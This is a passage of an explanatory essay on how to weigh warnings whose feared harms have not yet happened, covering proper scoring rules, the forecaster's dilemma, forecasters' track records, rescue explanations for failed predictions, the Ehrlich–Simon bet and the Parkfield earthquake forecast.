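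The patient in the story also raised the dose by a larger amount each time. On the same assumptions, the first 100 mg carried a 5% risk of death, the increase to 250 mg about 8%, the increase to 500 mg 14%, and the increase to 1,000 mg 33%. The doctor's advice was therefore most worth taking before the last increase, even though the earlier warnings had not come true.

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) works out the same pattern for lost objects. In one problem, a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. After four empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk at all drops to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17%. In general, if L is the starting chance that the object is in one of n equally likely places, and i of them are empty,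 the chance that it is in the next place is L/(n − iL). For the drug, L is 0.5, n is 4 and i is 2, which gives 0.5/3, or 16.7%.

Falk and colleagues take one of their examples from a geneticist whose dean had said he might telephone between 10 and 11 in the morning. The geneticist was putting bottles of flies to sleep and examining them under a microscope, and an interruption would let the flies wake and escape. By half past ten he thought the dean was less likely to call at all, yet he was more nervous about opening each new bottle. Falk and colleagues conclude that both reactions were right.

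A later step carries more risk only if the earlier steps have passed safely. In a Graham Greene novel, a host invites six guests to pull crackers from a barrel and says that one cracker contains a bomb. One guest, Mrs Montgomery, rushes to go first because she thinks the odds will never be as good again. If there is an even chance that the bomb is real, every place in the queue carries the same 1 in 12 risk before anyone pulls a cracker, so she gains nothing by going first. The last guest's risk rises to 1 in 7 only if the other five have all survived.

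### Is the risk really rising?

The result of the drug calculation depends on spreading the 50% chance of a threshold evenly across the dose range. Suppose instead that more of it falls at low doses, with 20% in the lowest quarter of the range, then 15%, 10% and 5%. The risk of the next step then falls after each safe one, from 20% to 19%, 15% and 9%. Two people could agree on the overall chance of a threshold, watch the same doses pass safely, and still disagree about whether the next one is more dangerous than the last, because the answer depends on what each believed about the drug beforehand.

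This is the most serious difficulty for *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. Alexander lists Castro's age, the drug, Putin's patience and the power of AI together as risks that must rise. He has mortality records from millions of people for Castro, but nobody has comparable records for Putin. Readers of the essay objected that enough pressure might make Putin give up rather than escalate, and that safeguards against AI may improve as fast as AI does. One reader pointed out that ever larger accelerators will push a proton closer to the speed of light without it ever getting there, so steady progress towards a point does not prove that the point will be reached.

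Alexander treats the risk of a coup as level from one election to the next. Someone who fears a coup could reply that each term gives a leader time to weaken the courts and appoint loyal officials, so the risk belongs on his list of rising ones. He may be right to reject that argument, but he would need evidence about courts and officials to do so, since terms without a coup are consistent with both views.

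Researchers can measure how a hazard changes if they can run enough trials, which they can't do with nuclear crises. They can do it with AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves). Ord had suggested that these agents fail at a constant rate as a task goes on, but dropped the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* after seeing a new analysis in which their failure rate fell the longer they had kept going.

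For rare events, signs of trouble can partly fill the gap. A reader corrected the Castro example by noting that many of the old people who die in a given year were already ill when it began, so a man who seems well faces a lower risk than the table gives for his age. Anyone who claims that a risk is rising should be able to say what the equivalent of illness would be, and whether it has appeared. Feynman, for example, could point to the eroded seals.

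### What counts as an occasion

In the formula, n is the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened, not the number of warnings. The three speeches of 1932 add only 1 to n because one war tested all three. The occasions must also test the risk in question. A patient who takes 100 mg of a drug every day for ten days learns a lot about the risk of that dose but very little about the risk of 1,000 mg.

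The answer in the Ukraine example depends on what counts as a new weapon, which is unclear. Three types of weapon at a 2% risk each leave the probability that the fear of escalation is right at 48.5%, but a hundred separate deliveries at 2% each would leave it at 12%. Estimating the total risk over the whole period first avoids this problem, because a total of 6% gives the same answer whether one splits it into three parts or a hundred.

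Some readers argued that weapons were the wrong thing to count. They thought Putin's decision would depend on how close he was to defeat, so deliveries that kept the front line roughly where it was had hardly tested the fear. The deliveries also aren't independent if he has a fixed limit in mind. In that case they are more like rising doses of one drug, and the drug calculation would suit them better than the formula.

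### Support from somewhere else

Silence that barely weakens a warning is still not evidence for it. The 2% theory in the table ends at 48.5% because it started at 50%, and nothing in the formula justifies that starting point. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 would still be at about 1 in 1,000 after three quiet occasions.

One reader asked how long a doctor should go on warning about a drug that is harmless. The calculation gives an answer if the warning has a deadline. In another reader's example, someone is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days and thinks every day equally likely. After 500 quiet days this person should still be 98% sure, and after 900 days 91%, but after 990 days only about 50%. Confidence in a theory can therefore stay high for most of the allotted time and then fall sharply near the deadline. If a warning has no deadline, or its deadline keeps moving,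 that fall never comes, so its supporters need another kind of evidence.

Sometimes people who warn of a risk have good evidence for it even though it hasn't happened yet. The Bet On It blog post *So Far* gives the example of a giant asteroid that astronomers can see heading for Earth. A long record of rising living standards would be no comfort, because the forecast rests on the law of gravity, which people have tested far more thoroughly than the idea that life keeps improving. The years before the impact would be quiet whether or not the astronomers were right, so the likelihood ratio for those years is 1. Someone who warns of a 2% annual risk that has never materialised needs a mechanism that others have tested in a similar way, or a count of comparable cases like the 1,477 earthquakes behind the Japanese advisories.

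## Score the person who warns

People may also believe a warning because the person giving it has often been right before. When the harm is rare, though, the share of correct forecasts is a poor measure of skill. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began to forecast, twice a day, whether a tornado would strike in each of eighteen regions of the United States. A guide by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research reports that Finley claimed to be right at least 95.6% of the time. A critic replied that anyone could reach 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. Ebert and Milne (2022) call this the accuracy paradox in *Rare and severe event forecast verification*.

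Finley had some skill, even though 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were wrong. Tornadoes came on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so a warning from him raised the chance of one from about 2% to 28%. He gave a warning before 28 of the 51 tornadoes (55%) and on 72 of the 2,752 occasions without one (2.6%), so he was about 21 times as likely to warn when a tornado was coming as when one wasn't. This likelihood ratio was 1 for the boy who cried wolf, because he was just as likely to warn when there was no wolf.

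### Two rules for marking a probability

Finley said only yes or no. Marking someone who gives probabilities takes a different rule, and a badly chosen one will tempt people to say things they don't believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters were "playing the system" in this way. His solution, now known as the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

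Brier penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

Brier also added the matching penalty for the forecast that the event would not happen, so the figures in his paper are twice as large as modern ones. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened:

logarithmic penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Someone who gives a harm a 5% chance gets a Brier penalty of 0.0025 if it doesn't happen and 0.9025 if it does. The logarithmic penalties are 0.051 and 3.00. Under either rule, a person's score is the average penalty over all their forecasts, and lower is better.

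Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect the best mark by stating their real belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other answer does equally well, and both of these rules meet that standard. To see why, take a forecaster who believes that the chance of harm is 5% and is wondering whether to announce some other figure, q. The forecaster expects the harm 5% of the time and no harm 95% of the time, so the expected Brier penalty is:

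0.05 × (1 − q)² + 0.95 × q² = 0.0475 + (q − 0.05)²

The last term is zero if q is 5% and positive otherwise, so exaggerating or understating the risk makes the expected mark worse. The expected logarithmic penalty, −0.05 ln(q) − 0.95 ln(1 − q), is also lowest at 5%, where it is 0.199. It is 0.240 for announcing 1% and 0.215 for announcing 10%.

A rule can look just as fair and still fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring. The same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.05 + 0.9q, which is lowest when q is zero. Under that rule, anyone who thought a harm less likely than not would do best to say it could not happen.

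### Twenty warnings and one harm

Suppose three people each give a probability of harm on the same 20 occasions. A says 5% every time, B says 60% and C says 0%. The table shows their average penalties if harm occurs on one of the occasions and if it occurs on none.

| Forecaster | Brier, one harm | Logarithmic, one harm | Brier, no harm | Logarithmic, no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5%) | 0.0475 | 0.199 | 0.0025 | 0.051 |
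| B (60%) | 0.35 | 0.896 | 0.36 | 0.916 |
| C (0%) | 0.05 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

If one harm occurs, A scores best under both rules. B was the only one who thought the harm likely on the day it came, but B also thought it likely on the 19 days when it didn't. A and C have nearly the same Brier score, but C's penalty under the logarithmic score is infinite because C had called the harm impossible.

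C gets that penalty for saying "impossible", not for giving a low estimate. If C had said 1% each time, the average logarithmic penalty would have been 0.240, not much worse than A's 0.199. People who say something will never happen seldom mean exactly 0%, so it is unfair to record their forecast as 0% unless they insisted on it.

If no harm occurs, C has a perfect score under both rules, but this proves little. The difference between two people's total logarithmic penalties is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. Twenty quiet occasions favour C over A by only 1/0.95^20, or about 2.8 to 1, but they favour A over B by more than 30 million to 1. A record without events therefore helps us tell careful forecasters from reckless ones, but hardly helps us tell them from complacent ones. If the true risk were 5% each time, C would still have about a 36% chance of a perfect record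 after 20 occasions.

### The forecaster's dilemma

If people look only at the day of the harm, B looks like the best forecaster of the three, with a Brier penalty of 0.16 compared with 0.90 for A and 1 for C. Someone who predicted disaster with certainty every day would look even better than B, with a penalty of 0.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues argue in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) that the public often judges forecasters only after disasters. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people at L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison in a case about their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A skilful forecaster who usually and rightly says that disaster is unlikely is bound to look bad when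 judged this way.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The first forecaster knew part of what determined each outcome and made the best possible use of it. The second always forecast zero. The third, an "extremist", always added 2.5 to the first forecaster's number. Over all the outcomes, their average errors were 0.64, 0.80 and 2.51 respectively, so the extremist was by far the least accurate. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 1.35, 2.04 and 1.16, so the extremist was the most accurate.

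The same thing happened with real forecasts of American economic growth from 1985 to 2011. Of four statistical models, the one that scored best over the whole period scored worse than the simplest one when only the weakest tenth or so of quarters counted. For inflation, scoring only the extreme quarters made all four models appear better at forecasting a year ahead than the current quarter, which makes little sense. The effect is strongest where events are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues gave their best forecaster much better information, the extremist scored worse than that forecaster even on the extreme outcomes.

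Forecasters who understand this have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that nobody checks the exaggerated forecast if the disaster doesn't come, and the forecaster gains a great deal if it does. Even without cynicism, people who overreact to weak evidence make more extreme predictions and so get more of the extreme successes. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang tested this idea in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. They concluded that correctly calling an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. NYU Stern's summary of their work, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, warns that someone who calls one crash may be a one-hit wonder.

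Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring every case, including those where no harm followed. It is safe to group cases by forecast, for example to check how often harm followed a forecast of 60%, but not by outcome. Statisticians have also devised proper scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes. Lerch and colleagues found that these helped little, and that when a sample has few or no extreme events, they favour whoever gave such events the lowest probability, which is the same advantage C had over A.

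Lists of failed prophecies, such as Mueller's, also select cases by outcome, but they include only the warnings that didn't come true. This is the same mistake as interviewing only the people who predicted the crash. If we score only the 19 quiet days, C beats A, and we don't learn that C ruled out the harm that came on the other day.

### When few warnings can be scored

Nobody has a track record of correct warnings about the end of civilisation. But people who warn of a distant harm usually have opinions about nearer events on the same subject, and those can build up a record within a few years. Someone who expects a technology to cause a disaster in 2040 should have some idea of what it will be able to do next year. Forecasting tournaments on AI have asked for both short-term and long-term forecasts for this reason.

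Credentials are a weak substitute for such a record. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* summarises a project of almost 20 years in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to divide probability among three possible outcomes of political and economic events. The experts did barely better than if they had given each outcome a third. Neither years of experience nor forecasting within their own field made a difference. The better forecasters drew on many small ideas and changed their minds when surprised, while the worse ones applied one big idea to everything. Lerch and colleagues add that Tetlock found the experts with the most media attention to be less accurate, so the warnings most people hear may come from the poorer forecasters.

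Many experts also misremembered their forecasts, claiming to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had, so a track record has to come from what people wrote at the time.

A good score on near-term forecasts is still only indirect evidence about a person's distant forecast. Someone may be good at predicting next year's products and have no special insight into whether those products will lead to catastrophe. Warnings are also harder to score when people act on them, because the action may change the outcome.

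A score means little until one compares it with what an uninformed person could have achieved. The usual comparison is with someone who gives the base rate every time:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's average penalty / base-rate forecaster's average penalty)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, and someone who does only as well as the base rate gets 0. The harm happened on one of the 20 occasions, so the base rate was 5% and A's skill score is 0. C's is −0.05 and B's is −6.4. A was careful, but a table of base rates would have given the same figure. Suppose a fourth person, D, said 50% on two occasions, one of which brought the harm, and 1% on the other 18. D's average Brier penalty is 0.025 and the skill score is 0.47. Although one of D's 50% warnings was a false alarm, D is the only one of the four who could tell dangerous occasions from ordinary ones.

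Brier made a similar comparison for ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Forecasting 20% every time, a plausible long-run average, would have scored 0.44, so the forecaster clearly knew something about which days would be wet.

Skill scores can be misleading because they are unstable in small samples, and the rarer the event, the larger the sample must be, according to the meteorologists' guide. Gneiting and Raftery say that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying scoring rule is, although for the Brier score the benefit of gaming them fades as the number of forecasts grows. They also advise comparing two people directly only on the same questions, because some questions are easier than others.

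Dismissals should be scored by the same rule as warnings. "There is almost no chance of that" is a forecast of perhaps 1% or 2%, and it should go on the form with a date and a source. "That is just hype" gives no probability, so the entry should be "not stated", as it was for Baldwin. If only the people who warn are scored, the people who dismiss them will seem reliable because nobody has checked their forecasts.

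### Scoring a sceptic

Dan Luu, the engineer who reviewed the track records of well-known futurists, has since reviewed that of Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of AI. Zitron writes long, angry and popular articles arguing that AI has stopped improving and that the companies behind it will collapse. He is therefore dismissing one set of predictions while also warning of a financial crash.

For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones. He then read or skimmed the linked posts and corrected entries that he thought misrepresented them. He dropped predictions that were unfalsifiable or bound to come true, and scored only those whose outcome was already known.

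Nearly all of them were wrong. In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. He also said Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job. Gemini reached 750 million by the end of that year.

A Reddit user claimed that Zitron had wrongly predicted OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the original post and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money. Luu left the prediction out because a company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other.

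That choice removes a correct prediction from Zitron's record, so it needs a defence. Luu argues that anyone could make thousands of such predictions at 99.99% confidence and end up with an excellent average Brier score. A better reason is that a base-rate forecaster would also get these predictions right with almost no penalty, so adding them barely changes the skill score.

The review has other limits. ChatGPT's list was not a random sample, and Luu marked it alone. He wrote that the post almost certainly contained errors, because reading so much bad reasoning had made him careless, and that a team of independent raters would do better. After publication, he corrected an entry in which he had mistaken a remark about one OpenAI model for a remark about another. Many of the predictions also rest on the same belief that AI cannot improve or cover its costs, so, like the three speeches of 1932,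 they are not independent failures.

Zitron's predictions are also harder to score because he didn't state probabilities. Luu judged from the wording that some should be read as at least "6 9s", or 99.9999%. A wrong prediction at that level has a logarithmic penalty of 13.8. If Zitron was exaggerating and meant 90%, the penalty is 2.3. The Brier penalties are closer together, at 1.00 and 0.81, so the Brier score is safer when a reader has to guess the probability. Zitron's record is poor by either measure, but it can't be scored exactly.

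Most of the predictions Luu found from after November 2025 also could not be scored, because they were unfalsifiable or had not yet come due. By then, Zitron had written that attaching dates to things was not very useful. When *Vanity Fair* asked him about his wrong predictions, he replied that he had learned a lot in two years, according to *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, a blogger's comment on Luu's review. That may be true, but he would need to make new predictions with dates to show it.

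Some of Zitron's defenders asked about all the people who had exaggerated AI's progress. Luu had already scored several of them. Ray Kurzweil's admirers often say that 86% of his predictions came true, but Luu checked the same predictions and found that 7% had. One person's errors don't make the other's predictions more accurate. Luu also found that the programmer Steve Yegge had predicted well, so the method doesn't give everyone a low score.

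### Checking the argument separately

A poor record is a reason to give less weight to a person's word, but it doesn't show that their next argument is wrong. Luu observes that someone could have Zitron's record despite sensible reasoning, while another person could be right every time for bad reasons. He therefore examined Zitron's reasoning too. Zitron's case against Meta relied on an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users, although most other estimates showed growth. Even if Facebook had been losing users, that would not have shown that the company was dying, because its revenue and profit were rising.

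Zitron also added up Anthropic's reported revenue figures for 2025, got $3.6 billion, and suggested that something was suspicious. The journalist Timothy B. Lee checked the spreadsheet and found that it left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice, and treated two months in the autumn as one. With these errors corrected, the figures were consistent. Lee could find the errors without knowing anything about Zitron's earlier predictions, and the same check would have supported Zitron if the sums had been right.

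A reader with limited time can reasonably use people's records to decide whose arguments to check first. The record matters most when the reader can't check the argument, for example because the evidence is secret or too technical to follow. The reader is then relying on the person's judgement, and should stay close to the base rate if that judgement has usually been poor. If the person has no record, the best available guide is the record of similar people, such as the scientists, officials and citizen advocates whose warnings Mazur compared.

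## Tell a flawed argument from an early one

People whose warnings have not come true often reply that they were right but early, and sometimes they were. But someone whose argument was wrong would probably say the same, so the reply is little evidence either way. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence other than the person's own defence.

### "I was almost right"

Philip Tetlock tested experts' political forecasts and, in a study published in 1998, examined how they reacted to being wrong. In 1988 some of the experts expected the Soviet Communist Party to become more authoritarian over the next five years. Some expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or become more oppressive, and some expected Quebec to leave Canada. Once the outcomes were clear, Tetlock questioned the experts again.

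Those who had been wrong were still nearly as confident as those who had been right. They rated their understanding of the forces at work at 6.5 on average on a 9-point scale, compared with 6.8 for those who had been right.

The gap between the two groups' ratings should probably have been wider. Suppose an expert's theory gave an outcome an 80% chance, a rival theory gave it 40%, and the expert began evenly split between them. If the outcome happens, the expert's confidence in the theory should rise to 67%. If it doesn't, confidence should fall to 25%. Ratings out of 9 are not probabilities, so nobody can calculate exactly how far apart the two groups should have been. But nearly equal ratings make sense only if the forecasts hardly tested the experts' theories, and few of the experts would have said beforehand that this was the case.

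The experts who were wrong relied on four main defences. The examples here are illustrations rather than quotations.

| Defence | How it might sound |
|---|---|
| Something outside the theory intervened | "The party would have tightened its grip if the economy had held up." |
| It nearly happened | "The plotters of 1991 almost won." |
| It will still happen | "Quebec will leave, but it will take longer than I thought." |
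| Politics is too unpredictable to test a theory this way | "Nobody should judge a theory of history by one forecast." |

Tetlock warned against dismissing these defences as excuses, because any of them could be correct in a particular case. His later chapter, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, leaves open whether using them is rational. He did find signs of bias. The experts who had been most confident used the defences most, as did those who liked simple explanations and settled answers. Experts who defended themselves strongly tended not to lower their confidence afterwards, while the others did.

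Even that pattern could be innocent, since someone with good reasons for a theory would be confident in it and find the defences plausible. But Tetlock also found that experts tended to accept near misses that rescued their forecasts and to reject near misses that threatened their theories, which is harder to excuse. For example, he asked how history might have gone differently if Germany had kept bombing British airfields and radar stations in 1940. Experts who believed that other states always combine to stop a would-be conqueror tended to reject the idea that Germany could have won.

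The best-known account of people defending a failed prediction is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, when the prediction failed, the believers held their beliefs more firmly and began seeking converts in earnest. Many people have since taken this as the normal reaction to a failed prophecy.

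Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used the researchers' newly opened notes to argue that the story is false. The group had been seeking converts for months before the date, and it broke up soon afterwards. Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. The researchers had also interfered. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority. He came back into the house and announced that his doubts were gone, and only then did Martin produce her famous message that God had called off the flood.

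Other scholars think some of the criticism goes too far. A historian quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* points out that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general, even though they gave up the flood prediction. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reposted *Psychology Today* column, adds that the theory the book launched now rests on thousands of experiments, though this defends the theory more than the book. Kelly also cites studies of other religious groups in which a failed date weakened belief or recruitment. People do not always believe more strongly after a prediction fails, and continuing to give a warning is poor evidence of delusion.

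### Four questions for a rescue explanation

A rescue explanation is an account, given after a forecast fails, that keeps the underlying argument intact. All four of the experts' defences are of this kind. Four questions help to separate the good ones from the bad:

1. Did the person mention this possibility before the forecast failed?
2. Does the explanation lead to a new prediction that could also fail?
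3. Is there any evidence for it apart from the failure it explains?
4. Would the person accept the same explanation from an opponent?

President Carter's oil warning does well on the first question because he stated his condition about rising consumption in the same speech. A condition added ten years later deserves less credit, since a forecaster who can choose the conditions afterwards can defend almost any forecast.

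The second question comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, and the first is closely related. Lakatos observed that scientists rarely give up a major theory because one prediction fails. They protect its central claims, which he called the hard core, by changing the secondary assumptions around them. He thought this was often reasonable. He called a research programme progressive if the changes produced new predictions and some of those came true, and degenerating if they only explained facts that were already known.

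Astronomy has an example of each outcome. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune about one degree from that spot. Mercury also strayed slightly from its predicted path, so Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it did not exist. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without Vulcan.

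Both times, the same man had tried to save the same theory with the same kind of argument. Nobody could have told the good argument from the bad one by how reasonable it sounded, but in both cases he said where to look.

Lakatos used Marxism as an example of a degenerating programme. Marxists had predicted that workers would grow poorer and that revolution would come first in the most industrialised countries. In his view, their later explanations of why neither had happened predicted nothing new.

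Lakatos set no time limit, because a programme that has been degenerating for years may recover. His distinction is therefore better for describing a warning's history than for deciding when to stop listening to it. *Theory‐Refuting Findings in Psychology* (2025) objects that he and other philosophers of science paid too little attention to what people lose by ignoring findings that refute a theory. Attention and money that go to a failing idea, or to a warning that its supporters have had to rescue several times, are not available for its rivals.

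The 1995 referendum in Quebec shows how the third question works. The separatists lost by fewer than 55,000 votes out of about 4.7 million, so an expert who had predicted secession and said "it nearly happened" could point to the count. Experts who had expected white rule to last in South Africa had a weaker claim. They often said that it could easily have continued without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. That may be right, but they had no similar count to support it.

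A vivid account of how something almost happened can also make it seem more likely than it was. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to consider how the Cuban missile crisis could have ended differently. This made them less sure that a peaceful ending had been inevitable, which may have been a healthy correction. But as the possibilities were divided into more detailed stories, some experts gave the stories probabilities that added up to too much.

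The fourth question helps identify explanations that people apply only to themselves. Suppose reform in South Africa had failed, and an optimist had blamed one stubborn president. Pessimists who would have laughed at that excuse can't fairly explain their own failed forecast by pointing to two exceptional leaders. Likewise, if the Quebec vote shows that those who predicted secession were almost right, it also shows that those who were certain Canada would hold together were almost wrong.

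A rescue explanation that does badly on all four questions could still be true, but it gives no one a reason to keep believing the warning as strongly as before.

### Check the steps that are already due

A warning about a distant harm usually depends on a chain of earlier events, some of which should have happened by now. It helps to list the events in order, put the expected date beside each, and check whether the ones that are due have happened. If they are happening in the right order but late, that suggests the warning was wrong about timing. The argument has a more serious problem if an early event happened and the next one did not follow.

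The Soviet forecast fails this check. If the Communist Party had been moving toward harsher rule, it should have been tightening its control by 1989 or 1990. Instead it allowed contested elections in 1989 and gave up its constitutional monopoly on power in 1990. Even if the coup of August 1991 had succeeded and brought the harsher rule that experts predicted, they would still have been wrong about the three years before it.

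The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass starvation, also expected population growth to use up natural resources and drive up their prices. The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would push prices down, and he invited Ehrlich to bet on it. Under the terms given by Our World in Data, Ehrlich could choose the resources, and he picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The two men bet on whether $200 worth of each, $1,000 in all, would cost more or less in September 1990 than in September 1980, after adjusting for inflation.

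The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, so the first step in Ehrlich's argument was right. But the real price of the five metals fell, by 36% according to Pooley and Tupy's *Luck or insight?* (2020), and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque.

A different starting year could easily have reversed the result of the bet, which Simon's supporters often treat as the end of the argument. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) repeated the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61 of them. According to a post on Econlib, Hannah Ritchie also found in a 2024 analysis that each man would have won in some decades. The post adds that Simon always admitted he could lose.

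The 99 periods overlap heavily and amount to only about ten separate decades, so 61.6% is a rough figure, but it still helps in estimating how strong the bet was as evidence. Suppose someone in 1980 was evenly split between two views. The first was that shortages were close enough to give Ehrlich a 90% chance of winning. The second was that metal prices would behave as they had in the past, which gave him about a 62% chance. His loss should have cut this person's confidence in the first view from 50% to 21%. If the first view had given him only a 70% chance, confidence would have fallen to 44%. The loss was therefore much weaker evidence against a cautious claim that shortages were imminent than against a confident one.

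If Ehrlich was right but early, prices should have begun a lasting rise at some point after 1990, rather than another swing. Whether he was right depends partly on how one measures scarcity. Between 1900 and 2018, the time a blue-collar worker had to work to buy the five metals fell by 89%, while the world's population more than quadrupled. This is stronger evidence against Ehrlich's argument than the bet was, but it isn't decisive. Wages rose a great deal over the same period, and a metal can become harder to mine while workers find it easier to afford.

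People on either side of a dispute can also use "he was lucky" as a rescue explanation. Donella Meadows, lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, described a smaller bet from the same year. The climate scientist James Hansen bet a sceptic named Ellsaesser $100 that a record warm year was coming soon, and 1990 broke the record. Ellsaesser paid, but said that Hansen had "lucked out" and that his opinion had not changed.

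Both excuses can be checked. Kiel and colleagues looked at the other decades and found independent evidence that Ehrlich had been unlucky. If Hansen had merely been lucky, temperatures should have dropped back after 1990. They did for a few years, but every year since 2001 has been warmer than 1990.

### Parkfield's late earthquake

Parkfield is a small town on the San Andreas fault in California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) forecast that the next would come before 1993.

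They reasoned that the movement of the Earth's plates loads this part of the fault by about 2.8 cm a year and that each earthquake releases about 60 cm, so reloading the fault takes a little over 21 years. In their model, the fault had to break once the strain reached a fixed limit, so an earthquake could come early but never late.

The 1934 earthquake did not fit the pattern, because it came only 12 years after the one before. Bakun and Lindh suggested that a magnitude 5 shock two days earlier had set it off early. When they left it out, the other dates fell close to a straight line, which put the next earthquake in January 1988, with a 95% range of 5.2 years on either side. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, theirs was the first earthquake prediction that the national evaluation council approved.

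The forecast window closed in 1993 without an earthquake. One of magnitude 6.0 struck on 28 September 2004, more than 16 years after the forecast's central date and 38 years after the previous one. *Comparison with the forecast*, from California's earthquake monitoring network (CISN), lists which parts of the forecast matched the earthquake and which did not.

| What the forecast or its model implied | What happened |
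|---|---|
| The same section of the fault would break | It did |
| The magnitude would be about 6 | It was 6.0 |
| The break would run from north-west to south-east, as in 1934 and 1966 | It ran the other way |
| A magnitude 5 shock would come shortly before, as in 1934 and 1966 | There was no foreshock |
| The fault would break when the strain reached a fixed limit | It held for about 16 years longer |
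| The earthquake would come between 1985 and 1993 | It came in 2004 |

Bakun and Lindh were broadly right about the mechanism but wrong about the timing. Strain was building on that part of the fault, and an earthquake of about the expected size released it. The idea of a fixed limit was wrong, because by 2004 the fault had stored up more than a metre of movement, at 2.8 cm a year, which was nearly twice what the model allowed. The earthquake was still no larger than usual.

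CISN traces the narrow window to the decision about 1934. Bakun and Lindh's explanation of that year does fairly well on the four questions, because they stated it openly beforehand and it led to a precise new prediction, but that prediction failed. If they had treated 1934 as an ordinary earthquake, the five gaps would have ranged from 12 to 32 years, and a standard 95% range based on them would have extended to about 2010, late enough to include the 2004 earthquake. CISN says that by later models the 2004 earthquake was not late.

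Bakun and Lindh also mentioned one possible excuse in advance. A magnitude 6.7 earthquake had struck Coalinga, 40 km away, in 1983, and they wrote that nobody knew how it would affect the timing at Parkfield. Someone who blamed Coalinga for the delay would therefore pass the first question, but only barely, because the same excuse could explain an early earthquake as easily as a late one.

Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, reject the view that the forecast was wrong only about the date. They argue that the earthquake differed in character from the one forecast, and that a simple rival theory would also have led people to expect it.

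A rough calculation supports them. Suppose earthquakes of this size strike Parkfield at random, once every 22 years on average, with no build-up towards a limit. The chance of at least one in the nine years from 1985 to 1993 would be about 34%. Bakun and Lindh gave 95%. Nine years without one therefore had a 66% chance under the random theory and a 5% chance under theirs, which favours the random theory by about 13 to 1. The random theory also gives an 83% chance of at least one earthquake in the 38 years after 1966, so the earthquake that eventually came only weakly supports Bakun and Lindh's model.

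If an event was likely to happen sooner or later anyway, its arrival is weak evidence that the argument predicting it was early rather than flawed. The evidence has to come from how well the argument predicted the details, and at Parkfield those results were mixed.

Jackson and Kagan also complain that later versions of the model have more adjustable parts, which makes them harder to prove wrong. Lakatos would have asked whether those versions predicted anything new. Bakun himself, with Aagaard and other colleagues, concluded instead that reliable short-term prediction was still not possible, in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005). They reported no obvious warning signs before the earthquake, even though researchers had surrounded the fault with instruments, and recommended working on forecasts of where the ground would shake and how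 hard.

### When the deadline keeps moving

Bakun and Lindh gave one time window and kept to it. Many people who give warnings revise the date, and the revisions are themselves evidence. In this invented case, an engineer changes the predicted date of a dam's failure every two years.

| Year of statement | Expected failure | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2030 | 10 |
| 2022 | 2031 | 9 |
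| 2024 | 2032 | 8 |
| 2026 | 2033 | 7 |

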